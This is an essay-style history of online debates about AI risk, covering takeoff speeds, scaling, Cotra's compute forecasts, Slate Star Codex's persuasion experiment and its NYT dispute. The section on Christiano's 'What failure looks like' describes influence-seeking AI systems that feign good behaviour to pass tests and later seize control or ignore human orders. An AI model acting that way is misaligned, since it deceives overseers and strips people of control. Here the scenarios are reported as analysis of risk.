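A later discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* brought out an odd feature of his economic test. Suppose human workers always produce 100 units a year, AI can do the same work, and AI output triples every year.

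| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling of total output comes between years 4 and 5. Output nearly doubles over the four years before that, and very slight growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this just about counts as a slow takeoff. Yet the economy looks almost normal for the first two years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans, and no four-year doubling would come before it.

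In that discussion, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30 per cent to 40 or 50 per cent, mostly for cases close to the boundary, and put a sudden leap at under 10 per cent. Another forum writer objected to using economic growth because people could lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe before growth picked up. The definition made the disagreement more precise, but the objection seems right, because economic growth measures the world's wealth rather than who controls it.

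### Two ways to lose control

In *What failure looks like*, posted on 17 March 2019, Christiano told two stories of how things could go wrong if AI took over without a sudden leap. He offered them in place of the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise, which he thought was probably wrong.

The first is about goals that are easy to measure. To get Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier and so widens the gap between the two. Companies pursue profit, eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding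 their failures and suppressing the complaints.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people at first notice these problems and choose better measures. Then the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI help, and the AI doing the correcting is also pursuing something easy to measure. Many people feel that something has gone wrong but can't agree on what. They do get richer for some time, and a country that slows down falls behind. There may be no moment when everybody sees that humans have lost control.

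The second story is closer to the older fears. Training tries out a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. Some of them may seek influence for its own sake. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation will score well, because scoring well gets it used more widely. Christiano called this an instance of "optimization daemons", which Hubinger and his colleagues renamed mesa-optimisers a few months later.

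He didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. The old argument that influence helps with almost any goal was a reason to think they might be common. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any is clever enough to gain from pretending to. Once influence-seekers exist, they are hard to remove, because testing whether they seem nice rewards those best at seeming nice. Any AI systems that do the testing may also seek influence.

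In Christiano's scenario, AI systems at first make themselves useful. A few fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into a larger response. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once. Each system now has more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from continuing to behave, and humans can't recover. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he added that it could also happen quietly. For example, military leaders might one day give an order and find that it is ignored.

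Neither story depends on one machine being far ahead of all others. This addresses the objection of people who rejected AI risk because they doubted a single system could leap ahead. It also makes the argument harder to test, because the early stages of the first story look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, as Christiano recognised.

Wei Dai and Carl Shulman, both longtime community members, objected to what the post left out. Dai listed several other routes to disaster, including AI propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane, and worried that one vivid story would make readers forget the rest. Shulman thought the post misled people by omitting the violence. He argued that if nearly all armies are robotic by then, losing control of AI means losing to an army. He pointed to a Vox article that described the post's first scenario as human irrelevance and took "influence" to mean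 skill at persuading people. Shulman thought "influence" referred to a more basic idea, that systems which try to gain power and numbers tend to end up with more of both.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Most of this argument could apply to almost any kind of machine learning. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text in material from the internet, but it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples.

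In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer well known on LessWrong, argued that once engineers have a design that works at any size, they can get increasingly intelligent behaviour mainly by making it bigger and giving it more data and computing power. They would not need any further breakthrough in understanding the mind. Branwen thought most researchers had missed this.

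The argument starts with what it takes to predict text well. A model's error can be measured in bits per character, and fewer bits mean better guesses. Branwen used rough figures to show what a model has to learn at each stage.

| What the model has learned | Error, in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Words and punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | under 3 |
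| How to write sentences that begin to make sense | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| Human performance | about 0.7 |

A model's early gains are large and easy, but later ones are tiny and require much more understanding. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" for a named person improves its average by less than 0.02 bits. To get the last few tenths of a bit, it must account for facts such as that ice cream put in a freezer does not melt and that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead.

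Branwen had never found this argument convincing by itself. A model might need more text than exists, or stop improving long before it learned to reason. GPT-3 mattered because its error had continued to fall along the curve that smaller models had followed:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Loss is the average error on a chunk of text, and C is the computation used in training, measured in units that put GPT-3's total at 3,640. The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of about 1.73, which a thousand times as much computation would lower to about 1.24. Branwen knew of nobody who could say what new abilities that drop would bring, or who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers.

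If this was right, how soon AI became dangerous depended largely on how much people would spend. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to train, which is expensive for a university but trivial for a government. Branwen also repeated Yudkowsky's complaint more harshly, saying that AI researchers had no coherent model of progress and would make the same reassuring public statements whether or not scaling worked.

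Others on the forum disagreed. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would have wonderful new uses but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Abstract reasoning would improve but remain a relative weakness, and the improvement would matter little. This prediction was reasonable given GPT-3's uneven performance, but it was wrong. By early 2026, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours.

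Branwen's mistakes about companies went in the other direction. In the 2020 essay, Branwen doubted that many organisations would change course, because Google and DeepMind did not share the belief in scaling held by some people at OpenAI. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that both were prioritising scaling. It also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In a note added later, Branwen calls this "the most important wrong prediction", as ChatGPT had panicked the companies into competing.

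### Cotra's forecast as a calculation

Open Philanthropy was deciding how to spend a large amount of money on AI safety and wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. It asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, for an estimate, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten. In September 2020, Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong and asked readers not to share its graphs on Facebook or Twitter because the numbers were still changing.

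She estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning software that would raise world economic growth from 2 or 3 per cent a year to about 20 or 30 if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. She based her estimates on several comparisons with biology, which gave the report its nickname, "Bio Anchors". Some were based on a network that does about as much computation as a human brain, and differed in whether it had to learn tasks that take seconds or tasks that take years. The highest estimate was the total computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90 per cent of her confidence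 among these comparisons and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

Next she estimated how quickly the requirement would fall as researchers found better algorithms. Finally, she estimated how much computation the richest project could buy each year:

computation available = money spent on training ÷ price of one operation

For each comparison, one can then work out the chance that the requirement in a given year is no more than what is available. The overall forecast is the average of these chances, weighted by her confidence in each comparison:

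P(affordable by year t) = sum of [weight × P(requirement in year t ≤ computation available in year t)]

The forecast date depends heavily on how fast computation grows. As a simplified example, suppose that a transformative model needs 10³⁵ operations, 10¹² times as many as GPT-3, and that better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending together multiply effective computation by 3.6 each year. Starting from 2020, reaching that level would take log(10¹²)/log(3.6), or about 22 years, which gives a date of 2042. Cotra's median was later, around 2050, partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast. She put the chance of a transformative model by about 2030 at less than 10 per cent.

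One reader called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He compared it to a climate model, and earlier forecasts to extending a line on a temperature chart. He thought Cotra's computation requirements were too high, but he liked being able to say exactly where he disagreed. Another forum writer, nostalgebraist, thought the complicated model was mostly an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. If they did, any requirement would eventually become affordable, even one based on 500 million years of evolution. He also noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image recognition. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on that forecast than on any other main part of the model.

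In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. This was a large change in two years, though well within her original uncertainty.

### The arguments of late 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions with other researchers in a series of written conversations, which they published that autumn and winter. The first, with Richard Ngo, was largely about whether a system that plans well enough to solve very hard problems could avoid being a dangerous agent with its own goals. Ngo was more hopeful that it could. Ngo then asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's three-year-old post.

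On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote his reactions to Christiano's case for slow takeoff as he read it, and Christiano then replied. Christiano had presented slow takeoff as the view on which AI changes the world sooner, because much has already changed by the time AGI arrives. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) opens with Yudkowsky calling this disingenuous, because people who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected AI's large effects to come at a later date.

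The main dispute was over what happens just before AGI. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a later summary, describes Christiano as expecting continuous progress and Yudkowsky as expecting a phase transition at around human level. Christiano's view implies that weaker AI would add enormously to the economy first, while under Yudkowsky's the world could look fairly normal until shortly before AGI. They disagreed less than their reputations suggest, since Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

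Yudkowsky also attacked Cotra's report, in a dialogue with an imaginary Open Philanthropy that *Bio Anchors* reproduces in part. He argued that people had been estimating the arrival of AI from biology for decades and that "it's never worked". They tended to put it about thirty years away, and Cotra's 2050 was thirty years from 2020. His imaginary opponent makes the good point that the same method would have given a date around 2050 in earlier years too, so it does not always give thirty years. Yudkowsky also argued that nobody in 1900 could have built an aeroplane by spending more on the methods of the day. If existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, he expected somebody to find a better one first.

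### How the forecasts look in 2026

Cotra's dates now seem too late, mostly because of one number. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, early 2026), Alexander compares her assumptions, and those in researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with Epoch AI's later measurements.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
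| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The paper Cotra relied on had found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. She used a lower rate because she thought progress on a narrow test would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms instead improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover. At the measured rate, the gap in the simplified example closes in about 12 years instead of 22. John Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

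Cotra's strange biological comparisons attracted most of the ridicule but hardly mattered. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. Nostalgebraist had been right to worry about hidden assumptions, although he had put more weight on the price of computers than on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had made the related criticism that the model was too confident because it used single values instead of ranges for some of its most important rates.

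Cotra's model gives 2030 with corrections made in 2025, so that date is not yet a successful prediction. It agrees with current opinion, which ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but many of the people who hold that opinion learned to think about the question from Cotra's report. The date also depends on what is being forecast, and one defender on the Effective Altruism Forum still gives a median of about 2045 for the tenfold jump in economic growth that Cotra was forecasting.

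In the wider dispute, Yudkowsky was closer about dates and Christiano about how AI has progressed so far. Alexander finds that progress up to early 2026 was mostly smooth and measurable, with no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected to invalidate the calculation. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because current methods succeeded quickly or because somebody replaced them, and the first now looks likely. The smooth progress doesn't refute his view of takeoff, because he expected a sudden jump only near human level. Christiano's test also remains open, since world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one.

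Whether AI takes off gradually or suddenly may matter less in practice than it once seemed to. In Davidson's model, discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, progress is continuous, but AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by value, to all of them in only about three years. Yudkowsky's claim that no "fire alarm" would bring agreement on when to act has also held up. After remarkable progress, forecasts now differ by a couple of decades at most, but people still do not agree on when to act.

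### After ChatGPT

Forum discussion changed again after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone try a capable language model. Researchers studied 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before the release and the year after. In a sample they read closely, they found two main ways of describing the danger. The older one, which they called abstract risk, was that a future AI with goals of its own would cause a sudden catastrophe. The other, tangible risk, was mostly that people would misuse existing systems, for example by removing a model's safety training for less than $200.

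To classify the rest, they wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used a language model to measure which set every post resembled more. The share of posts closer to tangible risk rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent after. On 40 posts that people had also classified, the program's classification matched their final judgement 85 per cent of the time. The discussion moved towards current systems, but most posts were still closer to the older kind of worry.

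The size of the shift is uncertain. At least one of the sentences used to represent tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, so posts written after its release may have scored as more tangible partly because they used the word. The study also found a smaller shift after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but that was less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The researchers concluded that LessWrong had not split into two camps, because 94 per cent of authors had written posts of both kinds. That figure includes posts the program could barely classify. When only the clearest examples are counted, it falls to 2.3 per cent, though few authors had written enough of those to appear in both groups. The two categories also leave out much of what forum writers had been arguing about since 2018. Christiano's first story, for example, involves neither a sudden catastrophe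 nor a criminal misusing a chatbot, so it fits neither category easily.

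## How did Slate Star Codex present AI risk to its readers?

The forum arguments about takeoff and timelines were long, and few people would have read them unless they already cared about AI. Slate Star Codex also reached people who came for other topics. In a post on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), which carries readings of the blog, Scott Alexander listed some subjects he had studied by surveying his readers, including the effects of birth order, the supposed dangers of beef jerky, and whether mathematicians have their own way of eating corn.

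Few of the blog's posts were about AI. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) refers to the blog's "750 or so" posts, while Alexander's main posts on AI between 2015 and early 2020 number about a dozen. He wrote others on AI, but even 60 would have been less than a tenth of the total.

Those posts drew attention well beyond the blog. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* lists the blog with *The New Yorker* and *The Economist* among the places that had featured OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* has an index entry for the blog.

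### Who read it

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020), posted five months before Alexander deleted the blog, reported 8,043 responses to that year's reader survey. That was close to the 8,171 in *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019) and more than twice as many as LessWrong's survey drew in 2016. Alexander released about 7,000 people's answers for anyone to analyse, but his post did not break them down by occupation or by opinions about AI.

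The comments give some idea of who Alexander's readers were. One reader compared the survey with national polls on the Democratic presidential nomination. Andrew Yang, who wanted to give every adult a basic income, had 26 per cent support among Alexander's readers and 4 per cent nationally, while Joe Biden had 6 per cent among readers and 28 per cent nationally. The comparison is rough because the polls covered only likely Democratic voters, but the readers were clearly not a cross-section of the public. Some worked in computing. One had been discussing the future of AI with colleagues at Google, and another, a machine-learning researcher, wrote to Alexander to dispute what he had said about GPT-2.

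Most readers probably knew something about AI risk already. In an experiment Alexander ran in 2016, only about 2 per cent of participants had never heard of the debate, and 60 per cent said they knew it fairly well. People who volunteer for an experiment about AI are likely to know more than the average reader, though, and some participants must have learned about the debate from Alexander.

### Starting from what readers would say

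Alexander had followed AI risk since about 2007. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he recalls that people at first told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were worried, people told him that no real expert was. He therefore collected the views of experts, including only highly cited senior professors and respected scientists in industry. Krakovna (2015) recommended his list to the Future of Life Institute's readers in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Such a list can show that serious people hold a view, but it gives no reason to think they are right.

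*Superintelligence FAQ*, which Alexander drafted in 2016, argues its case mostly under headings that a doubtful reader might say, beginning with "Sounds a lot like science fiction". The next is that AI is not yet as smart as a rat, so it is too early to worry. In reply, Alexander discusses Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. He supposes that Mars can support 10 billion people, that 100 colonists double their numbers every twenty years, and that they ignore the problem until the planet is three-quarters full. He calculates that they would wait 458 years and then have six years left. These figures are slightly wrong and should be about 523 and eight, but the error doesn't affect his point that exponential growth can leave little time to act once a problem is obvious.

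Alexander used another simple calculation to argue that AI might pass human level quickly. In his slow timeline, average humans score 100, Einstein scores 200, and computers gain two points a year, so they take fifty years to get from average human ability to Einstein's. But evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. It took no additional time to produce Einstein, who was an ordinary human variation. Alexander therefore redrew the scale with chimpanzees at 60, average humans at 98 and Einstein at 100. At two points a year, the fifty years shrink to one. The argument is easy to follow, but it assumes that steps that were quick for evolution will also be quick for engineers, which Paul Christiano disputed two years later.

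Alexander also argues that a machine locked in a cave with no internet connection would be "possibly safe but definitely useless". People would build it to do something like cure cancer, and if they injected millions of patients with a chemical it had designed, it would no longer be shut off from the world. Even if the first twenty teams to build such a machine were careful, the twenty-first might not be.

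### The persuasion experiment

Alexander wanted to know whether his FAQ worked better than other people's writing. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, posted on 22 September 2016, he asked readers to take a questionnaire and read an essay, and said he especially wanted people who thought AI risk was stupid. The last digit of a person's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth was a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation.

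Alexander put all five essays on his own site without their authors' names. This mostly kept the authorship hidden, as only about 10 per cent of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they read. About 70 per cent finished their essay, and another 22 per cent read at least half.

Alexander had chosen the main question in advance. It asked, "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", on a scale from 1 to 10. About half the participants answered the questions both before and after reading. The rest answered only afterwards, because Alexander worried that people who remembered their first answer would adjust it to please him. The two groups gave similar results, so he combined them.

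Scott Alexander reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) that concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point. All five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6. People who had read one of the four AI risk essays were significantly more concerned than those who had read Carroll, but concern did not differ significantly among the four essays. Alexander also asked participants about separate steps in the argument.

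| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The lowest scores were for human-level AI this century and a very fast takeoff. Alexander found this encouraging because he thought the case for concern didn't depend on either. The scores are not probabilities, and readers complained that they didn't know what a 3 meant. Four people gave the highest score to AI arriving this century, turning hostile and winning, then rated their own concern at 1 or 2.

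A month later, Alexander asked all the participants to take a follow-up survey. Using the data, a reader counted 3,627 people in the first round and 2,347 in the second. Average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, and roughly two-thirds of the original effect remained. All four groups given essays on AI risk were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

The half-point rise overstates the arguments' effect. Another reader counted how many people in each group had become more or less convinced, but did not explain which answers the count used.

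| Last digit of birth date | Essay | More convinced | No change | Less convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Wait But Why, *The AI Revolution* | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| 2 or 3 | Alexander, draft of *Superintelligence FAQ* | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| 4 or 5 | Lyle Cantor, *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI* | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| 6 or 7 | Michael Cohen, *Extinction Risk From Artificial Intelligence* | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
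| 8 or 9 | Carroll, placebo | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

Half of the placebo group also gave higher answers after reading their essay, although it didn't argue for worrying about AI. Perhaps people give higher answers when they see the same questions again, or when they know what the experimenter hopes to find. The difference between the placebo group and the others, about 12 to 14 percentage points, is the better measure of the essays' effect.

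Even that may be too high. One commenter thought people could tell which essays were trying to persuade them, and might say they agreed out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander replied that some placebo readers had asked him what their essay had to do with AI, so they evidently had not guessed its purpose. But one had thought that if this was among the best arguments for worrying, there could not be many good ones. Another found a new reason in Carroll's essay to doubt that people could simulate a human mind. Reactions like these would have lowered concern in the placebo group and made the AI essays look more persuasive.

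The four essays did equally well, which is odd because they emphasised different steps. Alexander found little sign that any of them was better at convincing people of a particular step. A commenter concluded that the logic hardly mattered and that reading any essay about AI risk simply brought the subject to mind. Alexander thought people who became more worried overall might have raised their answers to every question. His data can't separate these explanations, but the effect mostly lasted a month, which suggests the essays did more than briefly remind people of the subject.

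Within the group that took part, the comparison is fairly sound, because the last digit of a birth date has nothing to do with a person's opinions. But it can't show how the essays would affect people who wouldn't volunteer to read several thousand words about AI at a blogger's request. About 1,000 participants knew only a little about the subject, and their concern rose by 0.8 points. Alexander did not consider this very different from the overall rise of 0.5. These participants were still his readers and were used to his way of arguing.

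### Expert surveys and a chess game

In June 2017, *SSC Journal Club* (Alexander, 2017) discussed a survey of AI researchers that Yudkowsky used later that year in his essay on fire alarms. The organisers had approached 1,634 people, and 352 responded. Alexander considered the sample better than that of an earlier survey, which had drawn too heavily on futurist conferences. In *Viewpoint*, Grace (2018) reports that researchers from Asia expected machines to overtake people much sooner than researchers from North America did.

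Yudkowsky later focused on how much the wording of a question changed the answers. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander pointed out another inconsistency. The surveyed researchers thought AI research would be the hardest occupation on the list to automate and expected that to take about 80 years, yet they expected automating everything else to take another 40. Alexander wrote that they might have had some unlisted job in mind or not understood the question. The 40-year delay also fits badly with a fast takeoff driven by self-improving machines.

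By 2019 Alexander could write about a system his readers could try. That February, in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he showed them GPT-2's attempt at a homework question on the causes of the American Civil War, which described the war as "a war of slavery on behalf of capitalism". A second post, *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, argued that the program was a general pattern-recogniser rather than just an essay generator, and that because it took in text and produced text, it might attempt any problem that could be expressed as text.

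A machine-learning researcher who wrote to Alexander called GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet and served it back as slurry. Alexander replied on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) by comparing GPT-2 to a plagiarist. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word. A more careful one changes a few words, or even the structure. The most careful keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which we no longer call plagiarism. Alexander thought that people also blend what they have read, only more finely. The comparison makes it easier to see how imitation could gradually become understanding, but he gave no evidence that human minds work this way.

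In Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), Scott Alexander describes asking Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2 could learn chess from written records of games. Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser had a version working within a week. The model received moves only as short strings such as "e2e4", with nothing to indicate that they referred to a board. Alexander, a weak player, beat it but lost a rook. The model lost its queen because his clumsy opening looked like a standard one, and it played the standard reply, which was a blunder in that position.

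Several readers were less impressed. One pointed out that GPT-2 had trained on more chess games than any person will ever see. Another noted that it was predicting how the game would continue, not trying to win, so if its opponent played badly, it might predict bad play from both sides. Alexander ended by saying he still didn't know how impressed to be. His broader claim looked more plausible after GPT-3 came out later that year.

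### A review without a conclusion

In 2019, Alexander reviewed *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 200-page report by Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, on Slate Star Codex. He was unsure about its argument. He began by asking why people had stopped talking about superintelligence. He thought the field had matured, saying that nobody campaigns about nuclear security either, because competent institutions already work on it. His explanation is more cheerful than that of AI researchers from the period, who remember that most of their colleagues were not interested. He also complained that research since 2014 had become mathematical, hard to read and, "no offense", less interesting.

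Scott Alexander illustrated Drexler's idea with a superhuman Google Translate, which could handle puns in hundreds of languages but would still be a translation app and would not want to take over the world. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Drexler expected AI to develop the way engineers built machines, as a large collection of superhuman services without goals of their own. He thought somebody would eventually build a dangerous agent, but by then people would have services to help them detect and contain it. He worried more about criminals and hostile armies misusing the services.

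Alexander then raised three doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need general common sense. Drexler thought a service could have common sense too, but Alexander wasn't sure. Training a system in a simulated world might also produce an agent more easily than a service, perhaps without its designers noticing. And intelligence may depend on choosing what to look at or read next, which already involves some agency. Alexander also didn't understand why Drexler expected no pressure to build agents if they worked better. Later events support Alexander's view, since AI companies now build general models and use them as agents.

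People who read the review before publication told Alexander that Bostrom was still right. Alexander wrote that he had no real conclusion "either way". It bothered him that Drexler's idea now seemed like common sense, yet he had not thought of it when he read Bostrom in 2014, and he wondered what else he was missing. A commenter objected that LessWrong had been discussing the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI since at least 2012. Alexander admitted that he had read some of that discussion and failed to understand it.

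### Making the subject respectable

Slate Star Codex's 2020 review of Russell's *Human Compatible* is more enthusiastic. Alexander valued the book partly because of who wrote it and because it made superintelligence sound normal, and he could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along.

Scott Alexander particularly liked Russell's replies to sceptics. To the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions, Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet survive only because humans let them. To Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he answered that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

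Russell also proposed making AI safe by having the machine treat an order as evidence of what a person wants, rather than as the goal itself. If its owner told it to make paperclips, it would assume she probably meant it to use the metal rod in front of it. But it would allow a small chance that she meant the entire world, so it would ask. If it started turning her dog into paperclips and she lunged for the off switch, it would conclude that it was doing something she didn't want and let her switch it off, whereas the machine calculating pi would have no reason to.

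The difficulty is deciding what the machine should consider possible before it starts learning. Suppose a woman values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If a robot has never considered that her preferences might depend on the day, no amount of evidence will teach it that they do. But if it considers every possibility, it learns only what she wanted at 12:08 on one morning. Russell admitted that nobody had a working system that solved this. Readers found other problems. One asked whether the scheme meant robots must never fully learn what people want, since uncertainty makes them ask. Another imagined a machine that gives people what they secretly want, however much they beg it to stop.

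Alexander worried about how Russell's book persuaded people. It builds up to superintelligence from problems already in the news, such as fake videos, biased algorithms and lost jobs. Alexander thought the evidence for several of these was weak, and feared that people who joined every panic about AI would have no credibility left when it mattered. He half-jokingly called this approach "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides", since society rarely punishes people for being wrong, but it still made him uneasy. A commenter told him to trust that feeling, because if you give people the arguments that actually convinced you, they can weigh them against everything else they know.

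### Readers who were not convinced

Many of the blog's readers disagreed with Alexander about AI, often in detail. Commenting on the 2016 invitation, one wrote that a machine bent on turning the universe into paperclips could not count as intelligent, because it couldn't see what was wrong with its goal. Others answered that by intelligence they meant only the ability to solve problems, which is also how Bostrom had used the word. Another sceptic thought this definition was the weak point. He argued that if people can't say what intelligence is beyond knowing it when they see it, they can't predict how a far greater intelligence would behave. He compared AI risk to worrying about yetis while climbing in the Himalayas. Russell's chimpanzee example partly answers him, since humans dominated other animals long before anyone could define intelligence.

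A more specific objection concerned how the paperclip machine could go from running a factory to taking over the world. According to this objection, owners who want only paperclips have no reason to teach the machine psychology or hacking, and should be suspicious if it starts learning them. If they let it learn everything, they would surely give it more than one job. A defender replied that the paperclips were only a simplified example, and that the best solution to almost any problem can ignore human values. This is a fair answer about goals, but it doesn't explain how the machine would learn so much before anyone noticed.

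The bluntest critic commented on the review of *Human Compatible*. He called the worry "100% bunk" and thought self-aware AI was generations away. He argued that research on controlling such a machine would not apply, since nobody knew how the machine would work, and that it would waste money and encourage the kind of people who opposed nuclear power. Another reader asked him to imagine engineers in 2320 finishing a superintelligent computer without considering safety, and a second team arriving just in time with a box to bolt on that makes it safe. Safety probably has to be part of the design, so somebody has to work on it early. The critic had a point about some of the theory, since Alex Turner later came to think his own theorem about power had almost no bearing on alignment. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues' work on learned goals has held up better.

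The critic added that no argument would change his mind, citing "epistemic learned helplessness", the blog's term for ignoring clever arguments on subjects you aren't qualified to judge. Another regular objected that this was a reason to have no opinion about AI rather than a strong opinion.

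## Why did Slate Star Codex shut down, and what came of its dispute with the New York Times?

Scott Alexander deleted Slate Star Codex in June 2020 because a reporter planned to print his surname, Siskind, in the *New York Times*. He had written under his real first and middle names to keep the blog separate from his work as a psychiatrist. He returned in January 2021 on a new site under his full name, and about three weeks later the newspaper published a long, critical article about the blog and its place in Silicon Valley.

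### A story about the coronavirus

The reporter was Cade Metz, who covered technology. By about 1 June 2020 he was asking people in and around the rationalist community for interviews, after a reader of the blog told him the blog would make a good story. In the note that replaced the blog, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had described a mostly positive piece about an interesting gathering place for people in tech that had also been ahead of the curve on some aspects of the coronavirus.

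Alexander later said he didn't know whether this was the real reason. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a friend of his who spent many hours helping Metz, recalls in *A grand anticlimax* (Aaronson, 2021) that Metz also told him the community's early success with COVID-19 was part of why he wanted to write about it.

Aaronson credits several rationalist writers, including Zvi Mowshowitz, Jacob Falkovich and the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, with seeing the danger of Covid-19 in early 2020. They were then right about masks and airborne transmission before health authorities and newspapers were. On 23 March, Alexander posted a long review of the research on face masks. He concluded, against official American advice at the time, that masks would probably help protect the public in some circumstances.

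Aaronson made his list afterwards and didn't look for the community's mistakes, so it can't show that rationalists forecast the pandemic better than other people who were paying attention. He thought that knowing about this success might have changed how readers saw the community's worries about the more distant future. The list is fair evidence that these people noticed one danger early. But unlike pandemics, AI takeovers have no past cases to reason from.

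Metz never got to interview Alexander. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Alexander began by asking whether the article would include his real name, and they didn't get past that question. Metz talked to his editor, then told Alexander that the paper couldn't publish the article without his name. Metz said he was very sorry, and Alexander believed him.

Many of the blog's readers were more suspicious. They had worried about a hostile article since they heard that Metz was asking questions. Some thought the *Times* was punishing Alexander for a 4 June post against newspaper paywalls, or for defending Steve Hsu, a physicist whom critics had accused of racism. In the comments on Aaronson's *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, a reader pointed out that Metz had interviewed Falkovich on 1 June, before Alexander had done either. Alexander later told his readers that their conspiracy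 theories were false.

### The deletion and the reaction

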